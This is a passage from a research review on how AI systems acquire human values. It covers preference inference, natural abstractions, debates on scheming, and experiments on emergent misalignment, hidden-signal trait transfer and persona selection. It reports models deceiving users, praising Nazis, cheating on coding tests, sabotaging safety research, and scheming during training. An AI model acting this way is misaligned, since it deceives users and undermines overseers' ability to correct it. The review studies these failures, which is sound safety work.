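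Evidence does not correct values. Christiano's argument implies that it also does not correct beliefs about anything that people and models cannot check, which includes many of the facts a helpful model needs.

### Inferring values from behaviour

One of those facts is what people want. The obvious way to find out is to watch what they do, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines how much this can reveal. People often act against their own interests, so an observer has to separate what they want from how well they pursue it.

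In the formal version, a person's policy, π, gives the action they would take in every possible situation. A reward function, *R*, scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1. A planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain the person if

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π completely, so no further observation could help. Every reward function is still possible, because any *R* fits π when paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, some reward function would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

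This resembles the other No Free Lunch results, but the usual way around those, preferring simple explanations, does not work here. An invented example shows why. A father makes breakfast for his daughter every morning and watches television until one o'clock every night, although he has to get up at six. The table gives four explanations of his behaviour and what an AI system would do if it acted on each.

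| | What he values | How he chooses | What the AI system would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible explanation | His daughter's breakfast and enough sleep | Mostly well, but badly when tired | Help with breakfast and get him to bed earlier |
| Rational, with reward *R* | Whatever he does scores 1, and everything else scores 0 | Always picks the highest score | Help with breakfast and keep the television on |
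| Anti-rational, with reward −*R* | Whatever he does scores −1, and everything else scores 0 | Always picks the lowest score | Prevent breakfast and switch off the television |
| Fixed habit, with no reward | Nothing | Does the same whatever he values | Anything at all |

All four predict exactly the same behaviour. The last three are also very simple. Each consists of a description of what he does plus a short instruction, such as "pick the highest score". Since any explanation has to generate his behaviour, none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, *K*,

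K(each of these three) ≤ K(simplest possible explanation) + c

where *c* is the length of a few basic operations.

A second result applies to the sensible explanation itself. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both a person's true values and the planner adds only two minus signs to a program, so the reversed pair has almost the same complexity as the original.

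### How much the theorem shows

These results depend on the programming language, as all results about description length do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign take short programs. They find that the fixed habit does just as well under measures of simplicity that count both running time and length. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner does not help either, because the fixed habit has the simplest possible reward function and the rational explanation has one of the simplest planners.

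They conjecture, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than its rivals, and they give several reasons. One is that the sensible explanation has to include the exact size of every bias. For example, when experimenters had people think about the last digits of their social security numbers, the digits affected how much they would pay for various goods, seemingly more so for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a mistake has to include the size of the mistake for each good, whereas the three simple rivals do not. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, so a description of behaviour does not seem to settle the question.

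These reasons are not conclusive, because even a long explanation can be the shortest one that fits the behaviour. If the father's behaviour comes from wants and flawed planning, its shortest description may be an account of those wants and flaws. The three rivals would then be slightly longer, because each would have to contain the sensible explanation to generate the behaviour. Even a small difference in length can matter a lot under a prior that favours short programs, such as the one used in Solomonoff induction.

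The same reasoning also seems to count against relying on simplicity in physics. We could explain the history of the universe by its initial conditions and the laws of nature, or by an empty beginning and a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. But a physicist who only wants to predict events doesn't need to choose between these explanations, and an AI system that only has to predict the father's behavior doesn't need to choose among the four explanations of it. An AI system meant to help him does, because each explanation leads it to do something different. It is also less clear that people have anything like a single reward function than that the universe follows laws.

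So the theorem shows that simplicity isn't guaranteed to work, but doesn't prove that it would fail. Some very bad explanations of behaviour are almost as simple as the simplest one, and observing more behaviour would never rule them out.

People nevertheless interpret each other's behaviour, and they often agree. Nobody watching the father would conclude that he hates feeding his daughter. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. These assumptions are part of the human prior, so the claim that neural network priors resemble human intuitions is especially important for values. A model that shared the assumptions would tend to choose the sensible explanation, but fitting the world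 would not by itself lead a model to do so.

### What people say they want

The father may also say every morning that he should have gone to bed earlier, which seems to rule out the idea that he wanted to stay up. Language models have read a vast number of such statements, along with novels, advice columns and psychology papers.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, answers that speaking is behaviour too, so the theorem still applies. The "fixed habit" explanation just has to include a habit of expressing regret. People sometimes say things for effect, as dishonest politicians do, so a learner has to know something about what people want before it can tell when to take a statement literally.

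Armstrong leaves open whether the task can be done. In an optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as a case of bias, and add a few general assumptions, such as that people are at least weakly rational. From these, a model forms roughly the human concepts of preference, belief and bias. It can then use everything people have written about themselves as information, not just as behaviour. In a pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. For instance, the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally very close to a matter of taste. The model's concepts would then match the human ones on the labelled examples but differ elsewhere, as in the husky problem. Greater intelligence would not help, because only more labels could reveal the error.

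Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might help identify their values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and Bob is playing very confidently. Alice stays in the game, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and think she will probably win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think she will lose, based on his confidence. We could tell which goal she had if we could see whether her decision relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented each.

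A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same wants produce both, any difference between them must come from bias. The father watches television until one but would approve of a device that switched it off at eleven, which suggests that staying up is a mistake. The commenter expected this comparison to reduce the number of labels a model needs, though not to zero. The method cannot detect a bias that affects people's actions and approval in the same way.

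## How human-like a model's values need to be

If evidence corrects beliefs but not values, a model's values depend heavily on its prior, and a prior unlike the human one looks dangerous. Several researchers think this worry is overstated. Some expect a learner with a different prior to reach human values anyway, because the world or human writing would guide it to them. Others think a model can be safe without sharing human values.

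### Human values as part of the world

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asks what a learner would discover about human values just by trying to predict the world. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people could predict everything they did, so their values would be in it somewhere, but nobody could say where. The same is true of the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. But many trained networks have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

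Wentworth's explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a tree, such as the position of each molecule or the exact pattern of its bark, have no noticeable effect on anything far away, because noise from everything in between hides their influence. The concept "tree" summarises the information that does matter at a distance. A network with limited capacity needs such summaries because it can't simulate every detail, so many kinds of network should learn similar ones. If human concepts are also summaries of this kind, a prior that fits the world is enough to find them.

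Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural abstraction even though they are a jumble of tendencies that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. A tree is also a jumble, on this view, and people have values in much the same way as trees have branching patterns. In 2020, Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that networks trained for prediction would form a simple internal representation of human values, but later explained that this estimate was about the things people care about, and that it is less certain whether values themselves are a natural abstraction. This difference matters because a model could have the human concepts of pain, friendship and a promise and still weigh them against each other in an inhuman way.

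The model would also have to act on what it had learned. Data about what people want are only a proxy for their values, because they also reflect the collection method. Wentworth hopes the data are too noisy for a model to separate people's values from the effects of that method. A model that already had a simple representation of human values could then use it to predict the labels, and might never learn the details of the rating process. Anguita and colleagues derived a similar effect for simple networks, where fine-tuning tends to reuse whatever pretraining made easy to use. But raters are part of the world too, so a model that predicts the world well may also have a convenient representation of what raters approve of.

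The data would have to be good enough to point to human values but not so good that it reveals the rating process, and Wentworth warns that there may be no data that meets both conditions. Wentworth put the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent, assuming that the representation exists. The estimate for the whole path was about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Wentworth thought the most likely failure was that developers would keep whichever systems appeared to work.

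Critics also doubt the first step. One expected machine learning systems to take "the point of view of the universe" and not learn human categories at all. Quantum mechanics is mathematically simple, but most people could not tell its real experimental results from invented ones, so what is simple for one learner can be obscure to another. The image experiments give this objection some support. Networks use predictive features that people can't see, and vision and language networks agree on broad categories much more than on details.

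A defender can reply that people do get used to quantum mechanics if they see enough of it, and that everyday life supplies enough data for learners with different priors to reach the same predictions. But priors matter most where data are scarce or noisy, so this reply is much more reassuring about concepts like "tree" than about how to apply human values in situations nobody has faced before.

### Knowing values and acting on them

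Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that values are easier to learn than skills and should therefore generalize further. People write about their values all the time, so a language model picks them up in pretraining. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers as human raters would. The reward model can be a small addition to a pretrained language model, which suggests that the language model already represents most of what the scoring requires. Judging is also generally easier than doing. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they know how to get it. A model that is unsure about an outcome can also assume it is bad.

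Steven Byrnes disagrees with the conclusion but illustrates the argument well in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. Similarly, a model that had learned people's preferences could apply them to plans that no person could carry out.

Byrnes replies, as Soares does, that a model may know these preferences and still not act on them. As a model keeps making discoveries, it gains options that its training never covered. Byrnes compares its developers to Ev, an imaginary designer who gives people innate drives and tests the design in Africa 100,000 years ago. Ev makes people like novelty and beautiful views so that they will explore their surroundings. This works, but their descendants invent video games and explore imaginary landscapes from the sofa. The drive is the same, and no test in ancient Africa would have revealed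 the problem.

A commenter on Byrnes's review objected that developers tell a model far more about what they want than Ev told anyone. Language models are trained on court rulings, thousands of philosophy books and many accounts of how people felt about what others did. This makes it more likely that a model knows what people want, but it is weaker evidence about the model's motivation, because a model needs the same knowledge to predict text, whatever its goals. Byrnes also thought that the models of early 2025 hardly ever built new knowledge on their own discoveries, so their good behaviour could not show what would happen once models did. That description was fair then, but it is less true of the models of late 2026.

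Millidge concedes that a system trained to get the highest possible score from a reward model may find bad answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly, and does not claim to understand fully how training instils values. Even with these concessions, the argument supports the significant conclusion that ignorance of human values is unlikely to be the main problem.

### Whether people and networks learn alike

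If networks acquired values the way people do, their priors might resemble ours without special effort. Pope (2023), in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that people form values through a process that is not very complex and relies on principles close to those of deep learning. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope describes the brain as learning mostly by predicting its next sensory inputs, with a smaller amount of learning from rewards to steer it. Language models likewise learn mostly by predicting text, then train on rewards for a shorter period. On this account, human genes specify the learning process and some simple rewards, such as the pleasure of sweet tastes, but not the values an adult ends up with.

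Pope also suggests that some of our values are part of our priors. When people are asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. But the same tendency can produce false predictions. If experimenters punish groups of beetles for breeding too fast, people tend to expect the beetles to breed less for the good of the group, which is not what evolutionary biology predicts. A model with this tendency would make kinder plans but predict the beetles' behavior less accurately.

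Pope recommends copying the process that forms human values, because nobody can list everything that matters about them. Copying the process may preserve features that nobody thought to specify. Similarly, a photograph of a painting reproduces its colours more exactly than a hand-made copy, but the hand-made copy may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, points out that brains and language models learn differently. A pretrained language model outputs the text it predicts. A person who watches someone dance can't turn what they see directly into muscle commands, and imitates the dancer only if they want to. Brains therefore separate expecting something from wanting it, a distinction that isn't built into a pretrained language model. Brains also change permanently as people think through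 a problem, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed during use.

The rewards differ too, because human raters reward a chatbot according to their adult preferences, not the innate drives that helped to form those preferences. Byrnes suspects that the drive behind laughter involves hormone levels and signals deep in the brain, and would look nothing like an adult's sense of humour. Nobody yet knows what the drives behind compassion are, so developers could not copy them.

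Pope accepts that prediction and reward do not explain everything, and describes an experiment on rats that had learned to avoid a device that sprayed very salty water into their mouths. Researchers then injected the rats with a substance that made their bodies react as if they were badly short of salt. The rats went straight to the device, although its water had always been unpleasant. Their genes apparently contained a rule for redirecting what they had learned. Pope thinks language models can do something similar if developers label good and bad text in the training data and then ask the model for the good kind. That would reproduce the effect, but developers would first have to know which rules to include.

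Even a close similarity between people and networks might not help. Evan Hubinger made this point in reply to Alex Turner, who had worked with Pope on these ideas. Their exchange was in the discussion below *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk about models that behave well in training for ulterior motives. Turner had argued that image networks rely on texture because of their data. The networks are usually trained on small random sections of photos, which often cut off an object's shape but leave its texture. When the sections are larger, Turner said, networks learn to use shape, as people do.

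Hubinger replied that the data and the prior always determine the result together. People and networks both generalize well from real data, so they must share a lot of simplicity bias. But even if they shared 99 per cent of their inductive biases, the shared part might be only what every successful learner needs. That would explain why both can recognise a dog, but it would give no reason to expect them to have the same values.

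In the talk, Hubinger uses an analogy from Ajeya Cotra to show how much a preference for simplicity can leave undecided about a model's values. A child inherits a large company and has to hire someone to run it. One candidate wants to help, another wants to keep the child happy, and a third wants to use the company for private ends. All three may behave perfectly while the child is deciding. Hubinger argues that a preference for simplicity could favour schemers like the third candidate, because almost any goal, however simple, gives a schemer a reason to behave well during training.

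Robert Kirk, a reader, disputed this, arguing that a scheming model needs an accurate internal description of what its trainers reward in order to fool them. A model without ulterior motives could use the same description as its goal, so its goal need not be more complicated than the schemer's. Kirk's reply weakens the case for expecting schemers, but it doesn't show that simplicity would favour a helpful model. What the trainers reward may also differ from what they want.

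The vision experiments suggest that pretrained networks can have more in common with people than a bias toward simplicity. In the study by Demircan and colleagues, several versions of CLIP captured some human mistakes, and learning from human captions seems to have helped. The most human-like part of a network's prior may therefore come from human data rather than from any similarity between brains and learning algorithms. It is unclear whether this extends from sorting pictures to values.

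### What safe behaviour requires

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, accepts that networks may end up with strange, inhuman motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that such models could still be safe, because safety does not require their motives to be exactly right.

How closely an AI's motives must match human ones depends on its job. An AI that reshaped the whole future according to its own goals would need almost perfect goals, since pursuing slightly wrong ones to the extreme could leave little that people value. An AI that follows instructions and doesn't try to seize power needs only to behave well in the cases that arise. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an image network that recognises cats. The network may be right about nearly every new cat photo, even though adversarial examples can fool it where they would not fool a person.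 If it had to create the most cat-like image possible, a small flaw in its concept of a cat would probably matter much more.

Suppose a model has learned what Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty on every case in training but not on every possible case. Whether this is dangerous depends on which of the other cases the model meets. Similarly, two people, Bob and Sally, might disagree about what counts as honest in some far-fetched situations, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation has no particular reason to expect Bob to lie in it. Even if schmonesty does lead the model astray, the result may be odd behaviour rather than an attempt to take over.

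The argument works best for motives that rule out certain actions. A person with a firm rule against lying will not lie today, even if that means telling five lies next week. Such a person uses honesty to filter their options, then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than trying to be as honest as possible. Carlsmith guesses that a slightly wrong filter is less dangerous than a slightly wrong goal, and he would like to see a rigorous argument either way.

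Filters have problems of their own. Developers want some AI systems to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and a system that does this well will look for ways around obstacles. If it refuses to lie, it may mislead people with statements that don't count as lies. This makes it more likely to end up in the borderline cases where honesty and schmonesty are most likely to differ. The rule also needs the right weight. The system will break the rule when the stakes are high if it counts for too little, and may focus excessively on tiny risks of breaking it if it overrides everything else. Carlsmith notes that these difficulties would arise even for an AI with fully human concepts.

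Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is Carlsmith's main target, give the more direct reply. They argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options. If so, agreement in ordinary cases would matter little.

Carlsmith thinks developers could avoid much of this gap. They could do the safety training when a model is already as capable as it will be in use. They could then keep checking a random sample of its work, so that the cases where it could do harm would look just like the ones it is still being trained on. In the husky example, this would mean controlling how often huskies appear on grass.

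That control is weaker if the model is a schemer that behaves well only until it can safely misbehave, a problem that image classifiers don't have. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what a model will do in new cases. Carlsmith still describes relying on such motives in AI systems smarter than people as extremely dangerous. The argument mainly concerns systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers find a better approach.

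### Concepts with no settled answer

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes cases in which a model would need to be much more human-like. An AI needs no subtle judgement to see that it should not kill everyone or secretly copy itself to another computer. Deciding what counts as manipulation is much harder. Brainwashing clearly does, but emotional rhetoric may or may not. A model that could predict how a person would react to each possible wording would face this question in almost every conversation.

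The model could not always ask a person, because some situations would be too complicated to explain and others would leave no time. The person might also say yes to one description of the case and no to another, so the model's choice of description would determine the answer. Yet Carlsmith thinks that AI systems systematically manipulating people would be a catastrophe on the scale of losing control of the future.

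Carlsmith compares philosophers' work on unfamiliar cases to out-of-distribution generalization, with our judgements about familiar cases serving as something like training data. For example, existing moral practice does not settle whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with the same starting values could extend them in different ways, and perhaps none of these is objectively correct. We may still care a great deal that AI systems extend our concepts as we would, even though we can't describe how we do it and it may depend on accidents of human psychology. The right answer would then be whatever people would endorse after reflection.

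A new technology is either safe or not, so very different kinds of mind could learn to judge its safety. But if only human reflection determines whether a piece of rhetoric is manipulative, fitting the world is not enough, and a model has to extend the concept of manipulation roughly as people would. A very capable model could predict how people would extend it, but the model would also have to be disposed to extend it that way itself. It could still reason differently from humans and reach acceptable conclusions, as people who disagree slightly about honesty can. But Carlsmith expects these borderline cases to leave much less room for such differences.

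Some borderline cases matter less. Someone who values life may wonder whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but the features that make the case doubtful also make it less important. Carlsmith suggests postponing some difficult questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until safe AI systems can help with them. Questions about manipulation can't be postponed, because those systems could already manipulate the people they were helping.

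### If moral facts exist

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, there may be a correct answer about manipulation, and a learner might find it without resembling people. But a prior that fits the world would be enough only if several other things were also true.

A model could learn the moral facts only if they showed up somehow in its training data. To predict whether people will keep their promises, a model has to know what they believe about promises, but not whether those beliefs are true. Carlsmith points out that ethics never gets the kind of feedback that forecasting does. We can observe a moral consensus forming, but not whether it is correct.

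Human writing could provide the missing evidence if people's moral beliefs were at least roughly accurate. Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on this. Their premise is that natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, connects these arguments to the problem of giving AI systems the right values. If the arguments succeed, human text would contain very little information about moral facts, even if such facts exist. A prior that resembled ours would then also be a poor guide to morality.

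A model might be able to discover moral truths by reasoning alone, as mathematicians discover theorems, but only if its prior favoured the right starting points for that reasoning. Raters would also have to avoid training the model out of correct conclusions that they disagreed with.

The model would then have to act on what it had found. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be wrong without some motive to avoid it. Others deny this. Even if it is true of people, the motive might be weak, or an AI might represent moral facts without making moral judgements in this sense. Finally, people would have to accept the results. An AI that took over the world to do what was objectively right would still count as rogue by Carlsmith's definition, which covers any takeover, however good its consequences.

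### Which people the prior should resemble

If moral facts can't provide the standard for a model's values, the standard has to come from people, and people disagree. We can use the human ceiling from the vision experiments to estimate how much agreement to expect, but not to decide whom a model should agree with when people differ. Two models could each agree with people as much as people agree with each other and still give opposite answers about the pigs.

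Carlsmith treats "whose version of philosophy?" as the same kind of question as whose values an AI should have, and assumes only that the answer is some person or group. Because some humans are sociopaths or sadists, as Dale and Saad note, resembling some human or other is a very low standard.

A commenter on Carlsmith's 2026 essay sees a more basic problem in how much people disagree about philosophy, even within a single tradition. The commenter thinks many of their ways of doing philosophy must therefore be wrong. Developers could build their own tradition into AI systems and impose it on everyone else without consent, or they could try to reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or some compromise between them, mistakes included. The commenter finds none of these options acceptable.

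Byrnes raises a related difficulty for the idea that models can simply learn what people want. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and Byrnes thinks the risk of a catastrophic lab leak far outweighs the benefits. A model that adopted these governments' preferences would help with the research. To try to talk them out of it, a model would need a standard other than their current preferences, and Millidge's argument doesn't provide one.

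Almost everyone agrees that an AI should not kill people or lie about its motives, so human disagreement about values does little harm in such cases. Carlsmith considers these cases the most urgent for safety. For the rest, Byrnes mentions the possibility of giving AI systems social and moral drives like ours and accepting whatever they come to want after learning and reflection. People already do much the same with the next generation, without knowing what it will choose. Such an AI would not have to agree with anyone in particular, but its drives would have to be much more human than those of an AI that only follows instructions safely.

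## Experiments on how trained values spread

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the end of the level" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the network usually ran past it to the end, still clearing the obstacles skillfully.

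Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal nobody intended. As with the huskies on snow, the training data fit both patterns equally well. Most people would have guessed that the coin mattered, because they know coins from other games, but this network had been trained only on CoinRun.

A language model already has a prior from pretraining when later training shapes its values. Since 2025, researchers have studied the effects of this prior by training a model on one kind of behaviour and measuring what else changes.

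### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for code and the reply contained a security flaw without warning the user. The trained model then praised Nazis, gave malicious advice and deceived users in conversations unrelated to code. It misbehaved in about 20 per cent of its answers to eight questions selected for the test, while the original model never did. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment".

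*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that in control experiments, the effect did not arise when the replies contained secure code or when the exchanges presented the insecure code as educational. The effect therefore came from examples in which someone received insecure code without asking for it and might use it unknowingly, not from insecure code alone.

The change in the model was also incomplete. In the 2026 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says the same model may answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Repeated training runs on the same data also produce different amounts of misbehaviour. Weaker models misbehaved much less after training on insecure code, perhaps because a model has to understand why hiding the flaw is wrong before it can generalize from that. Other datasets, such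 as bad medical advice, do affect weaker models.

Researchers at Anthropic found the same effect in a more realistic setting. They trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research the researchers used it to help with.

Some measurements overstate the effect. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, appeared misaligned on the usual test even after training on several harmless datasets. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the test had counted as misaligned several kinds of response that did not show a broad change. This does not account for the GPT-4o results, since training on secure code produced no such effect, but it makes percentages from different studies hard to compare.

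### Whether people would generalize the same way

Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. The team also ran a small survey asking people to predict the outcome, and the respondents did not expect what happened.

The survey shows that people's intuitions about language models were wrong, but it doesn't show that the model generalized in an inhuman way. That depends on what people would have concluded from the same examples. Someone who read thousands of exchanges in which a programmer hid flaws in code for trusting customers would probably suspect the programmer of dishonesty in other matters too. But someone who had to write such code for a living would not usually come to admire Hitler. The model's behaviour looks more like the result of judging a stranger's character than of changing one's own.

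Some related results are easier to recognise as inferences a person might make. Evans and colleagues trained a model to answer requests for bird names with names that had fallen out of use since the nineteenth century. When asked about recent inventions, the model then mentioned the electric telegraph, and it also expressed outdated views about women. They found this by accident, and it happens with only some models. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 harmless facts about Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which identified him on its own. The model then called itself Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the training data contained no politics. A well-read person could also have identified him from these facts.

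Other results are harder to interpret this way. Training on wrong answers to maths questions can cause emergent misalignment, although most people would attribute such answers to ignorance rather than malice. Even training on terrible taste in films has a small effect.

Models can also pass on values through data with no visible meaning. Researchers gave a model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers often developed the same liking. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a version in which the first model was a copy of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. Even after the researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, training on the rest could make another model misaligned. The liking for owls spread when both models came from the same base model,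 but not between, for example, a GPT model and a Llama model. If the numbers had carried a meaning that readers of human text could pick up, the liking should have spread between those models too. No person would learn to love owls from a list of numbers, so here the prior clearly differs from the human one.

### A prior over characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for most of these results. To predict text, a language model has to learn what different people and fictional characters would say. On this account, a chatbot's replies are what one such character, the Assistant, would say, and post-training selects and refines that character. Training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that message, so to predict the example's effect, we should ask what sort of character that is.

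In Bayesian terms,

P(character | replies) ∝ P(replies | character) × P(character)

where P(character) comes from pretraining. The table applies this to the insecure code, with invented numbers. The second column gives the prior, the third the chance that such a character would slip a flaw into a given piece of code, and the last the result after two flawed replies.

| Character | Before training | Chance of a hidden flaw | After two examples |
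|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful in everything | 98.9% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Malicious in everything | 1% | 50% | 90.9% |
| Malicious only about code | 0.1% | 50% | 9.1% |

Two examples all but rule out the helpful character. Thousands more would not change the odds of 10:1 between the other two, because both write flawed code equally often. Those odds come from the prior, and human writing contains many more people who are generally malicious than people who are malicious only when they write code. (The arithmetic exaggerates how complete the change is, since the real model still gave mostly good answers.)

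The hypothesis also explains why the effect largely disappears when the user asks for insecure code. The replies are nearly the same, but a helpful character would also give them when asked. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising the child for playing a bully in a school play.

Examples of good behaviour on other subjects should be evidence against the generally malicious character. Evans and colleagues tested this by training a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice on how to make money quickly, but when asked about making money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. With the normal recipes in the dataset, the bad behaviour was limited to subjects connected with the sea, a broader category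 than poisoned fish. Few characters in human writing are malicious only on those subjects, so this result fits the hypothesis less well than the insecure code result does.

### Evidence from inside the models

If training selects a character the model had already learned in pretraining, the selection should be visible in the model's internal activity. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that largely controlled emergent misalignment. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it improved the behavior. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Other researchers found a direction in models' activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This direction existed before the models were trained as assistants, when it seemed to represent helpful human professionals.

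The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a rival explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Earlier results suggest that this is not the full explanation. In a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported that the effect also appears in models that have not yet been trained on human preferences and so have less safety training to erode. Erosion also does not explain why a model would call itself Hitler or describe the telegraph as a recent invention.

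Marks and colleagues discuss model behaviours that do not look like any human character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it is, answered "No" and then corrected itself. Certain strings of gibberish make models comply with harmful requests. They compare these cases to a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature, but is still writing a character in either case. Similarly, they argue, a model may be portraying the Assistant badly because its own abilities are limited.

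This is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a bad portrayal. Most of the supporting results were also known before Marks and colleagues wrote, so they are weaker evidence than successful predictions. The internal evidence may also be skewed because, as Marks and colleagues note, the patterns researchers can interpret may be mainly those left over from pretraining, while anything newly learned in later training goes unnoticed. The number sequences are another difficulty for the hypothesis, since no type of person is known for writing them.

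Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the hypothesis covers. On one view, the model only portrays characters, and a good Assistant would be enough for safety. On another, the model has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. The experiments on insecure code are compatible with both views, because they show only that training can change the character.

To the extent the hypothesis is correct, the prior that governs how values spread comes largely from human writing. That supports the resemblance claim, but it doesn't make the prior safe, because the characters a model can learn from that writing include villains and the hostile machines of science fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a common example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks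 and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of the model's later training rewarded that goal.

### Whether good behaviour spreads too

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether one good habit can imply a good character, as one bad habit may imply a bad one. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model invent difficult conversations that called for them in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. In one, a user preparing a blog post asks about a medical study that the model cited earlier but the user cannot find. A good reply withdraws the claim without inventing another source.

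The researchers then trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. These conversations made up 5 per cent of the training, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers had built independently, and it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

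A stricter version of the experiment used only conversations about health. The resulting model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. The table shows four of the tests, where higher scores mean better behaviour.

| Test | Standard training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
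| Questions about its values and aims | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Broad misalignment, as in the insecure-code work | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. The first is large, and conversations about medicine have no obvious bearing on coding tests. The transfer also worked in the other direction. A model whose extra conversations excluded health and science improved on tests of medical advice.

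Jagadeesh and colleagues tested several alternative explanations, including that the conversations alone caused the improvements. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with the original reward improved on seven.

Refusals explain some, but not most, of the gain. The trained model refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2 per cent, and 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 per cent. But when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

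The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real users, which makes them look less like tests. The model did better on 14 of these, though the average gain was only 3.6 points. Part of the improvement could therefore come from recognising tests, or the tests based on real data may be harder to improve on.

So good behaviour can spread widely, but the study does not show whether it spreads as easily as bad behaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. In one that had not yet had reinforcement learning, scores on the last two tests in the table fell by 0.46 and 0.36, whereas training on the health conversations had raised scores on those tests by only about 0.04 each. These changes are hard to compare because a score that starts at 0.94 can rise by at most 0.06, and the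 experiments used different starting models and training methods.

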